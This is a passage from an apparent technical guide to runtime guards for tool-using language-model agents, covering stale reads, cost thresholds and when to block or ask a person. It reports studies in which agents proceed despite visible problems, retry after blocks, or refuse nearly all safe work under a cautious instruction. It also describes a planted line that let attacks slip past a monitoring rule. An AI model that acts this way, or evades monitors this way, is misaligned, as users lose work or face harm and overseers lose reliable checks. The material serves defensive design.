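A refund may involve a payment, an accounting entry and an email to the customer, each in a different system. The payment can succeed while the accounting entry fails and the email times out. Software that calls these systems can't guarantee that either all three steps happen or none do unless the systems support a joint commit, and most outside services don't. Atomix sends two irreversible effects one after the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which one went out.

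A guard therefore needs to record each step separately as done, not done or unknown. Once a payment is confirmed, the guard can rely on it having happened, and must not let the agent restart the whole refund because the email failed. It can allow a missing step to run again once the target system confirms that the first attempt failed and can't still go through.

For a step with an unknown result, the guard assumes whatever makes the safety condition false, as it does for any missing fact. After the refund times out, this means opposite assumptions for different proposals:

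| Proposed next action | What must be true | What the guard assumes about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the order again. | Nobody has refunded it. | It went through. |
| Make another refund from the same daily budget. | The total stays within the budget. | It went through. |
| Email the customer that the shop has paid. | The refund exists. | It didn't go through. |
| Close the complaint as settled. | The customer has the money. | It didn't go through. |

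A guard that stores one guess, such as "failed", will be wrong for half of these.

A single step can also be incomplete. In Mansoor and colleagues' invoice task, a record may exist without its amount, so a check that only looks for the record would report success. Their check also compares the invoice number and the amount.

In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in vLLM, software that serves language models to many customers and reuses stored work between requests. When they interrupted the loading of some stored data, the index still listed all of it as available. A second customer's request then used parts that had never been written, and in all 10 runs the model produced a tool call naming the wrong customer. The researchers didn't execute the calls.

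Clean-up can be incomplete too, because a compensating action may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made some of these actions fail in 600 trials, and Atomix correctly reported leftovers in 43 of them. When the test was repeated with that reporting switched off, all 600 trials were listed as clean, although 36 weren't. A guard that relied on those results would have treated a booking that still existed as cancelled.

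## Choosing whether to allow, reread, wait, ask or block

A guard often has to decide whether to allow an action when a fact it needs may be out of date or missing. It can allow the action, read the fact again, wait, ask a person, or block. The best choice depends on how likely the safety condition is to be false and how bad each mistake would be.

### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the condition is false, H the harm if the guard then allows the action, and B the cost of blocking an action that was safe. The average costs are:

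```
allow:  p × H
block:  (1 − p) × B
```

Allowing is cheaper when p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

```
p < B / (B + H)
```

Suppose an agent wants to delete a dataset that nothing seems to use. Deleting it while a job still needs it would cost 10,000 GBP, and keeping it unnecessarily would cost 50 GBP. The guard should therefore allow the deletion only if p, the probability that a job still needs the dataset, is below 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5%. For the 80 GBP refund, a double payment would cost 80 GBP. If refusing a valid refund would cost 10 GBP in staff time and goodwill, the threshold is 10 / 90, or about 11%.

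The age of a read gives an estimate of p. If the condition was true at the read, and changes that make it false arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance that at least one has arrived after time t is:

```
p = 1 − exp(−r × t)
```

Suppose the dataset's record changes once an hour on average, and ten changes in a hundred make deletion unsafe. Then r is 0.1 per hour, and the costs in GBP grow with the age of the read as follows:

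| Age of the read | p | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.03% | 3 | 50 |
| 1 minute | 0.17% | 17 | 50 |
| 3 minutes | 0.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 83 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 952 | 45 |

When the last read is five minutes old, blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing, but an authoritative reread, which adds a fixed loss of 1, is better than both. After the reread, the only remaining risk is that the value changes before the commit. If the commit follows a second later, that risk adds about 0.28, for a total expected loss of about 1.3. With these numbers, rereading is better than allowing the action on the old value once that value is more than about five seconds old.

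If the guard can't reread, the same formula gives a maximum age for the data it has:

```
t = ln(1 + B / H) / r
```

This is three minutes for the dataset and would be about 71 minutes for the refund at the same rate of change, because a mistake with the refund does much less harm.

When a condition requires several facts to be true and they change independently, their r × t terms add up. A guard should therefore leave the facts that change most often until last. For the refund, it can check the delivery first and look for an earlier refund just before the write.

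Zheng and colleagues describe the choice similarly. Their loss function adds together penalties for an unsafe write, an unfinished task, extra reads and human help.

### Estimating the rate of change

Search engines face the same problem when they decide how often to revisit web pages. The survey *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) credits a 1998 paper by Coffman and colleagues with the model in which pages change at random times. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) calls it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows the exact change rates in advance. A guard's operator can often estimate these rates more easily than a search engine can, because a business system may keep a log of every change.

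Research on crawling also found that when a crawler can make only a limited number of visits, the schedule that keeps its cache freshest on average may never revisit pages that change too often, because the new copies would go stale almost immediately. A guard that reads from a cache refreshed this way would have the oldest copies of the fastest-changing facts, so those are the facts it most needs to read directly from the system that owns them.

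An operator can also estimate p as the fraction of past actions that had an invalidating change between the read and the commit. This doesn't require changes to arrive at random. If none of n past actions had such a change, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the dataset's p is below 0.5% would therefore take about 600 past deletions without one.

The random-arrival formula can be badly wrong when changes come in bursts. Suppose a colleague refunds any given order once every ten hours on average, but the same complaint often prompts both the agent and the colleague to act. If the colleague issues the refund within five minutes in one case in five, p is 20%, while the formula gives 0.8%. Estimating p is no use when an attacker can change the fact at will. Such facts need a conditional write or a reservation.

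### Rereads that don't help

In the formula, t is the age of the data, which may be much greater than the time since the guard received it. A reread from a replica that runs two minutes behind returns data that is two minutes old. For the dataset, p is then 0.33%, and the expected loss from rereading and then deleting is about 34, compared with 1.3 if the guard rereads from the owner.

Suppose instead that the replica stopped receiving updates an hour ago. Every reread returns hour-old data, and the loss from allowing the deletion is about 950. A guard that measured the data's age from its own reread would calculate a loss near zero. The guard should therefore check how up to date the replica is, and treat the data's age as unknown if it can't.

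Waiting helps when the missing information is already on its way, as when a standby is catching up with the primary. But the guard's other reads get older during the wait. If the permission service takes ten minutes to recover, the guard has to check again for an earlier refund before it allows the action.

### Planning for the worst possible change

A guard can also avoid probabilities and allow an action only if it would be safe in every state that could have arisen since the last read. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, apply this rule to shields, which are programs that replace a machine's unsafe actions with safe ones. In their example, a car detects a pedestrian, but the observation reaches the shield late:

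1. The shield takes the pedestrian's last known position.
2. It works out everywhere the pedestrian could have gone since then, given a maximum walking speed.
3. It allows the car's next action only if the car can still stay safe from all of those positions.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the action with a safe one, such as braking.

In a driving simulator, cars with these shields avoided collisions in every scenario tested. Longer delays made the shields brake earlier and more often, frequently for dangers that never appeared. The researchers measured this cost in a simpler game, in which a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child who chases it. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each, for one of the two versions of the shield they tested:

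| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Times the shield intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The worst-case rule works for pedestrians because they can move only so far in half a second. There is no similar limit on how much a database record can change in that time. A colleague could have refunded the order a millisecond after the guard read it, so the possible states always include "already refunded". The rule would therefore block every refund that relies on an unprotected read, even a very recent one.

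An old reading can still be useful when something limits how fast the fact can change. Suppose a team may spend 1,000 GBP a day, and the payment system lets it spend at most 50 GBP a minute. Five minutes ago, the guard read that 600 GBP had been spent. The total can now be at most 850 GBP, so a refund of 80 GBP is within the limit. Seven minutes after the reading, the total could be 950 GBP and the same refund could exceed the limit, so the guard has to read the total again. Locks and reservations have a similar effect because they rule out some changes.

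*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) requires a robot controlled by a language model to get a fresh observation after each action that changes the world, before it takes another action that depends on the state. If observation keeps failing, the robot stops instead of guessing from old images.

### When blocking causes the harm

Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but blocking an agent's action can do more damage than allowing it. The threshold B / (B + H) shows how far actions can differ. The costs below are illustrative:

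| Action | Harm if the condition is false | Cost of blocking if it is true | Allow if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a dataset | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Refund 80 GBP | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Disable an account that seems compromised | 200 | 50,000 | 99.6% |

Failing closed suits the deletion, because the loss may be permanent and the delay does little harm. It also prevents an attacker from getting unauthorised actions through by overloading the permission service. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

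For the compromised account, the same policy would help the attacker. If the guard blocks the agent from disabling the account whenever it can't confirm the compromise, the attacker can keep using the account by overloading the service that holds its security status. Wrongly disabling the account locks an employee out for an hour, while leaving a compromised account active may expose the company's data. The guard should therefore let the agent disable the account unless it is almost certain that the account is safe.

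A reversible first step can reduce the harm of a mistake. The guard could let the agent suspend the account at once but require confirmation before deleting it. It could also let the agent move the dataset to an archive and delete it a month later.

A guard should also check what the later steps need before it allows the first irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a user's flight and only then found that they couldn't make the new booking. A guard that checked each call separately might allow the cancellation and then correctly block the booking, leaving the user without a flight.

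A guard therefore can't use one default for every action. Someone who understands each action has to choose its default, and the guard's error handling has to apply that default when a read times out.

### What false alarms cost

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues show how missing history leads to false alarms in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They replayed recorded sessions of GPT-4o agents from the AgentDojo benchmark through MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against formal rules. Each of their five general rules required an approval before one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules fired in 70.1% of successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 harmless sessions (29.3%). With so few harmless sessions, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 22% to 38%.

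The logic worked correctly, but the recordings contained no approvals. Each AgentDojo session has a single user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. The rules therefore fired on every action classed as risky. They fired in 79.2% of harmless banking sessions, where tasks often involve payments.

Some of the missing context was available elsewhere in the recordings. One rule fired on any transfer, while a narrower rule fired only if the recipient had never appeared in the customer's account data. The narrower rule reduced false alarms in the banking sessions from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

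The narrower rule created a new weakness. When the researchers planted a line that listed the attacker as a known recipient, the rule missed 94% of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. The trick failed when the rule accepted a recipient only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This change did not reduce detection or add false alarms.

Whether a guard should block after an alarm depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a successful attack, and the general rules perform as they did in the replay. In 1,000 sessions, they would raise about 293 false alarms and 0.7 true ones. The probability of an attack after an alarm is then about 0.24%, which is below the 0.5% threshold for the dataset. Even if an attack does 10,000 units of harm and a block does 50, blocking on every alarm would do more harm than ignoring the alarms. A quick further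 check would be better than either. The researchers consider rules with this error rate suitable for choosing sessions for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

### Whether the model's own doubt helps

An agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p because it reflects little about changes the agent hasn't seen. Zheng and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each proposed action and compared the answers with whether the action was safe. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe action received more confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.40 and 0.57. In the main set of proposals, 87% fell in the highest of ten confidence bands, so confidence differed little between safe and unsafe actions. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better.

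This is what one would expect, because nothing the models had seen revealed the change.

Confidence is more informative when it concerns evidence the agent has seen. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on difficult research questions. The models' stated confidence at the end of a task predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty averaged more than 0.60, partly because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. A guard usually must judge an action before the task is finished, when these measures are weaker.

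Past results may predict failure better than the agent's stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared the two on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps where failed attempts often look successful. Stated confidence scored 0.72 at predicting failure, while an estimate based on past attempts scored 0.86.

#### Seeing a problem and still acting

Agents often proceed even when a problem is visible. AgentAbstain contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that determines whether the agent should act or hold back. In one example, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 while the official register lists 2025. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%.

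In some tasks, the problem appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after receiving the tool result that revealed the problem. Models were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report. The tests used models from early 2026 and before, and the newest ones may do better, but these results don't support letting the agent decide when a guard should step in.

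#### Training a separate controller

A separate program could make the choice between asking, searching and acting. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained one by saving a simulated task at 1,036 points and trying every permitted kind of action from each. They scored the results as follows:

```
utility = success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error
```

A critical error is an irreversible action without the required authority. Researchers compared several ways of choosing an action with a baseline that always took the one kind of action that had worked best. Relying on the model's stated confidence scored 0.011 below this baseline. Weighing that confidence against costs scored 0.002 above it, and the trained controller scored 0.009 above it. These differences are small, and the controller was not clearly better at choosing actions on unfamiliar types of task.

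The full system completed more tasks on average, but critical errors became more common in every test where the researchers report them. The weights may have contributed, because λ and η were both 1 in the comparison above, so an unauthorised irreversible action counted no more than a failed task. In the dataset example, the harm is 200 times the loss from blocking. The researchers describe their result as an improvement in competence, not safety.

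#### Turning doubt into reads

A list of specific doubts to check may be more useful than a number expressing overall doubt. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the software holds back a proposed action while the model lists specific suspicions, each stated so that a read could settle it. The model then gathers evidence for and against each one, and is instructed not to treat plausibility as evidence. This could prompt an agent to look for an earlier refund it had forgotten to check, but if the system it reads from is out of date, the answer will be too.

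### Instructions to be careful

Telling an agent to stop when it is unsure can make it refuse almost everything. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, compared such an instruction with a guard outside the model. The guard checked that the call had all its required fields, that the state was confirmed and that the user had approved the action. They used 120 simulated situations in which the agent should stop and 24 in which it had everything it needed to proceed:

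| Model | Measure | No policy | Instruction only | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | unsafe cases stopped | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | safe cases completed | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | unsafe cases stopped | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | safe cases completed | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unsafe cases stopped | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | safe cases completed | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

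With the instruction, GPT-4o completed one of 24 safe cases and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini completed more safe cases with the instruction than without it, so the effect of an instruction is hard to predict for a new model. The guard did better on both measures with all three models, though 24 safe cases are too few for precise rates.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend a different response to each kind of gap. If the request lacks a detail, the agent asks the user for it. If the agent can't confirm the state, it makes one limited check and then hands over to a person. If the agent lacks authority, it states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. Their prototype retries the state check up to five times, half a second apart. That is long enough to catch a change that takes a second to appear, but too short for a replica that is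 two minutes behind.

### What to tell a blocked agent

After a block, the agent may simply try again. Zheng and colleagues tested how the wording of the guard's notice affects this. They used 1,839 blocked proposals from four small models, all in situations where no retry could be safe. The table gives the share of blocks after which the agent retried:

| Notice to the agent | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
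|---|---|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a read from a replica | 48.2% | 96.5% | 26.9% |
| The version has changed, with the current state | 26.6% | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| A precondition failed, with the current state | 5.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0% |

Qwen needed little more than the current state to infer that the action was no longer valid. Llama usually retried the action unless the notice mentioned a failed precondition. Naming the exact condition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the minimum meaningful difference.

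The guard has to check every retry regardless of how the notice is worded, so a better notice mainly reduces wasted calls. The experiment can't show whether a strongly worded notice discourages agents from retrying when it would be safe.

When a check blocks an action, the notice should show whether a condition was false or could not be checked. An agent that reads "The refund limit is now 50 GBP, and this refund is for 80" knows to seek approval or give up, while one that reads "The permission service did not answer" knows to try again later. If the notice is only "blocked", the agent has to guess which of these applies.

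Agents also need a way to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove. After gathering enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, the agents made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34% continued to the limit of 80 steps. Giving them a tool for passing the problem to a person sharply reduced these extra calls. Agents rarely gave up too early, with or without the tool.

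### Asking a person

Asking a reviewer costs time, and the reviewer may miss the problem. If asking costs A, and the reviewer catches a share c of the cases in which the condition is false and never rejects a safe action, the average cost is:

```
ask:  A + (1 − c) × p × H
```

For the same five-minute-old read of the dataset, with A at 20 GBP, asking a reviewer who catches 90% of the bad cases costs about 28 GBP, compared with 50 GBP for blocking. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 64%, blocking is cheaper. Anthropic's paid testers caught a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. At that rate, asking would cost about 92 GBP, more than allowing the deletion without review. An authoritative reread, at 1.3 GBP, is still by far the cheapest option. Asking makes more sense when a person knows something the guard can't read, or has the authority to accept the risk.

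A reviewer who is shown the same outdated value that the guard used can't catch the change, so c is zero and asking for approval takes time without reducing the risk. The review screen should therefore show the current value of each fact, where it came from and how old it is.

The facts also keep changing while the request waits. In OpenAI's toolkit, a tool call that needs approval pauses the run. The application can save the run's state, resume it much later when the decision arrives, and carry out the approved call. The documented steps don't include rereading the facts behind the approval, so a developer has to add that. If the read of the dataset was five minutes old when the request went to a reviewer, and the answer takes an hour, p rises from 0.8% to about 10%. A guard that rereads after the approval removes nearly all of this added risk. If the action draws on a shared budget, the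 guard may also need to reserve the amount during the review.

The reviewer may not answer at all. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent attach a default to a question, to be used if nobody replies within a set time. Setting the default is again a choice between failing open and failing closed, so it should depend on the consequences of the action. In the earlier examples, the default should be to keep the dataset and to suspend the compromised account.

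CHAP also records an agent's reason for holding back, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. If many requests reach reviewers because one service keeps timing out, repairing that service will help more than adding reviewers.
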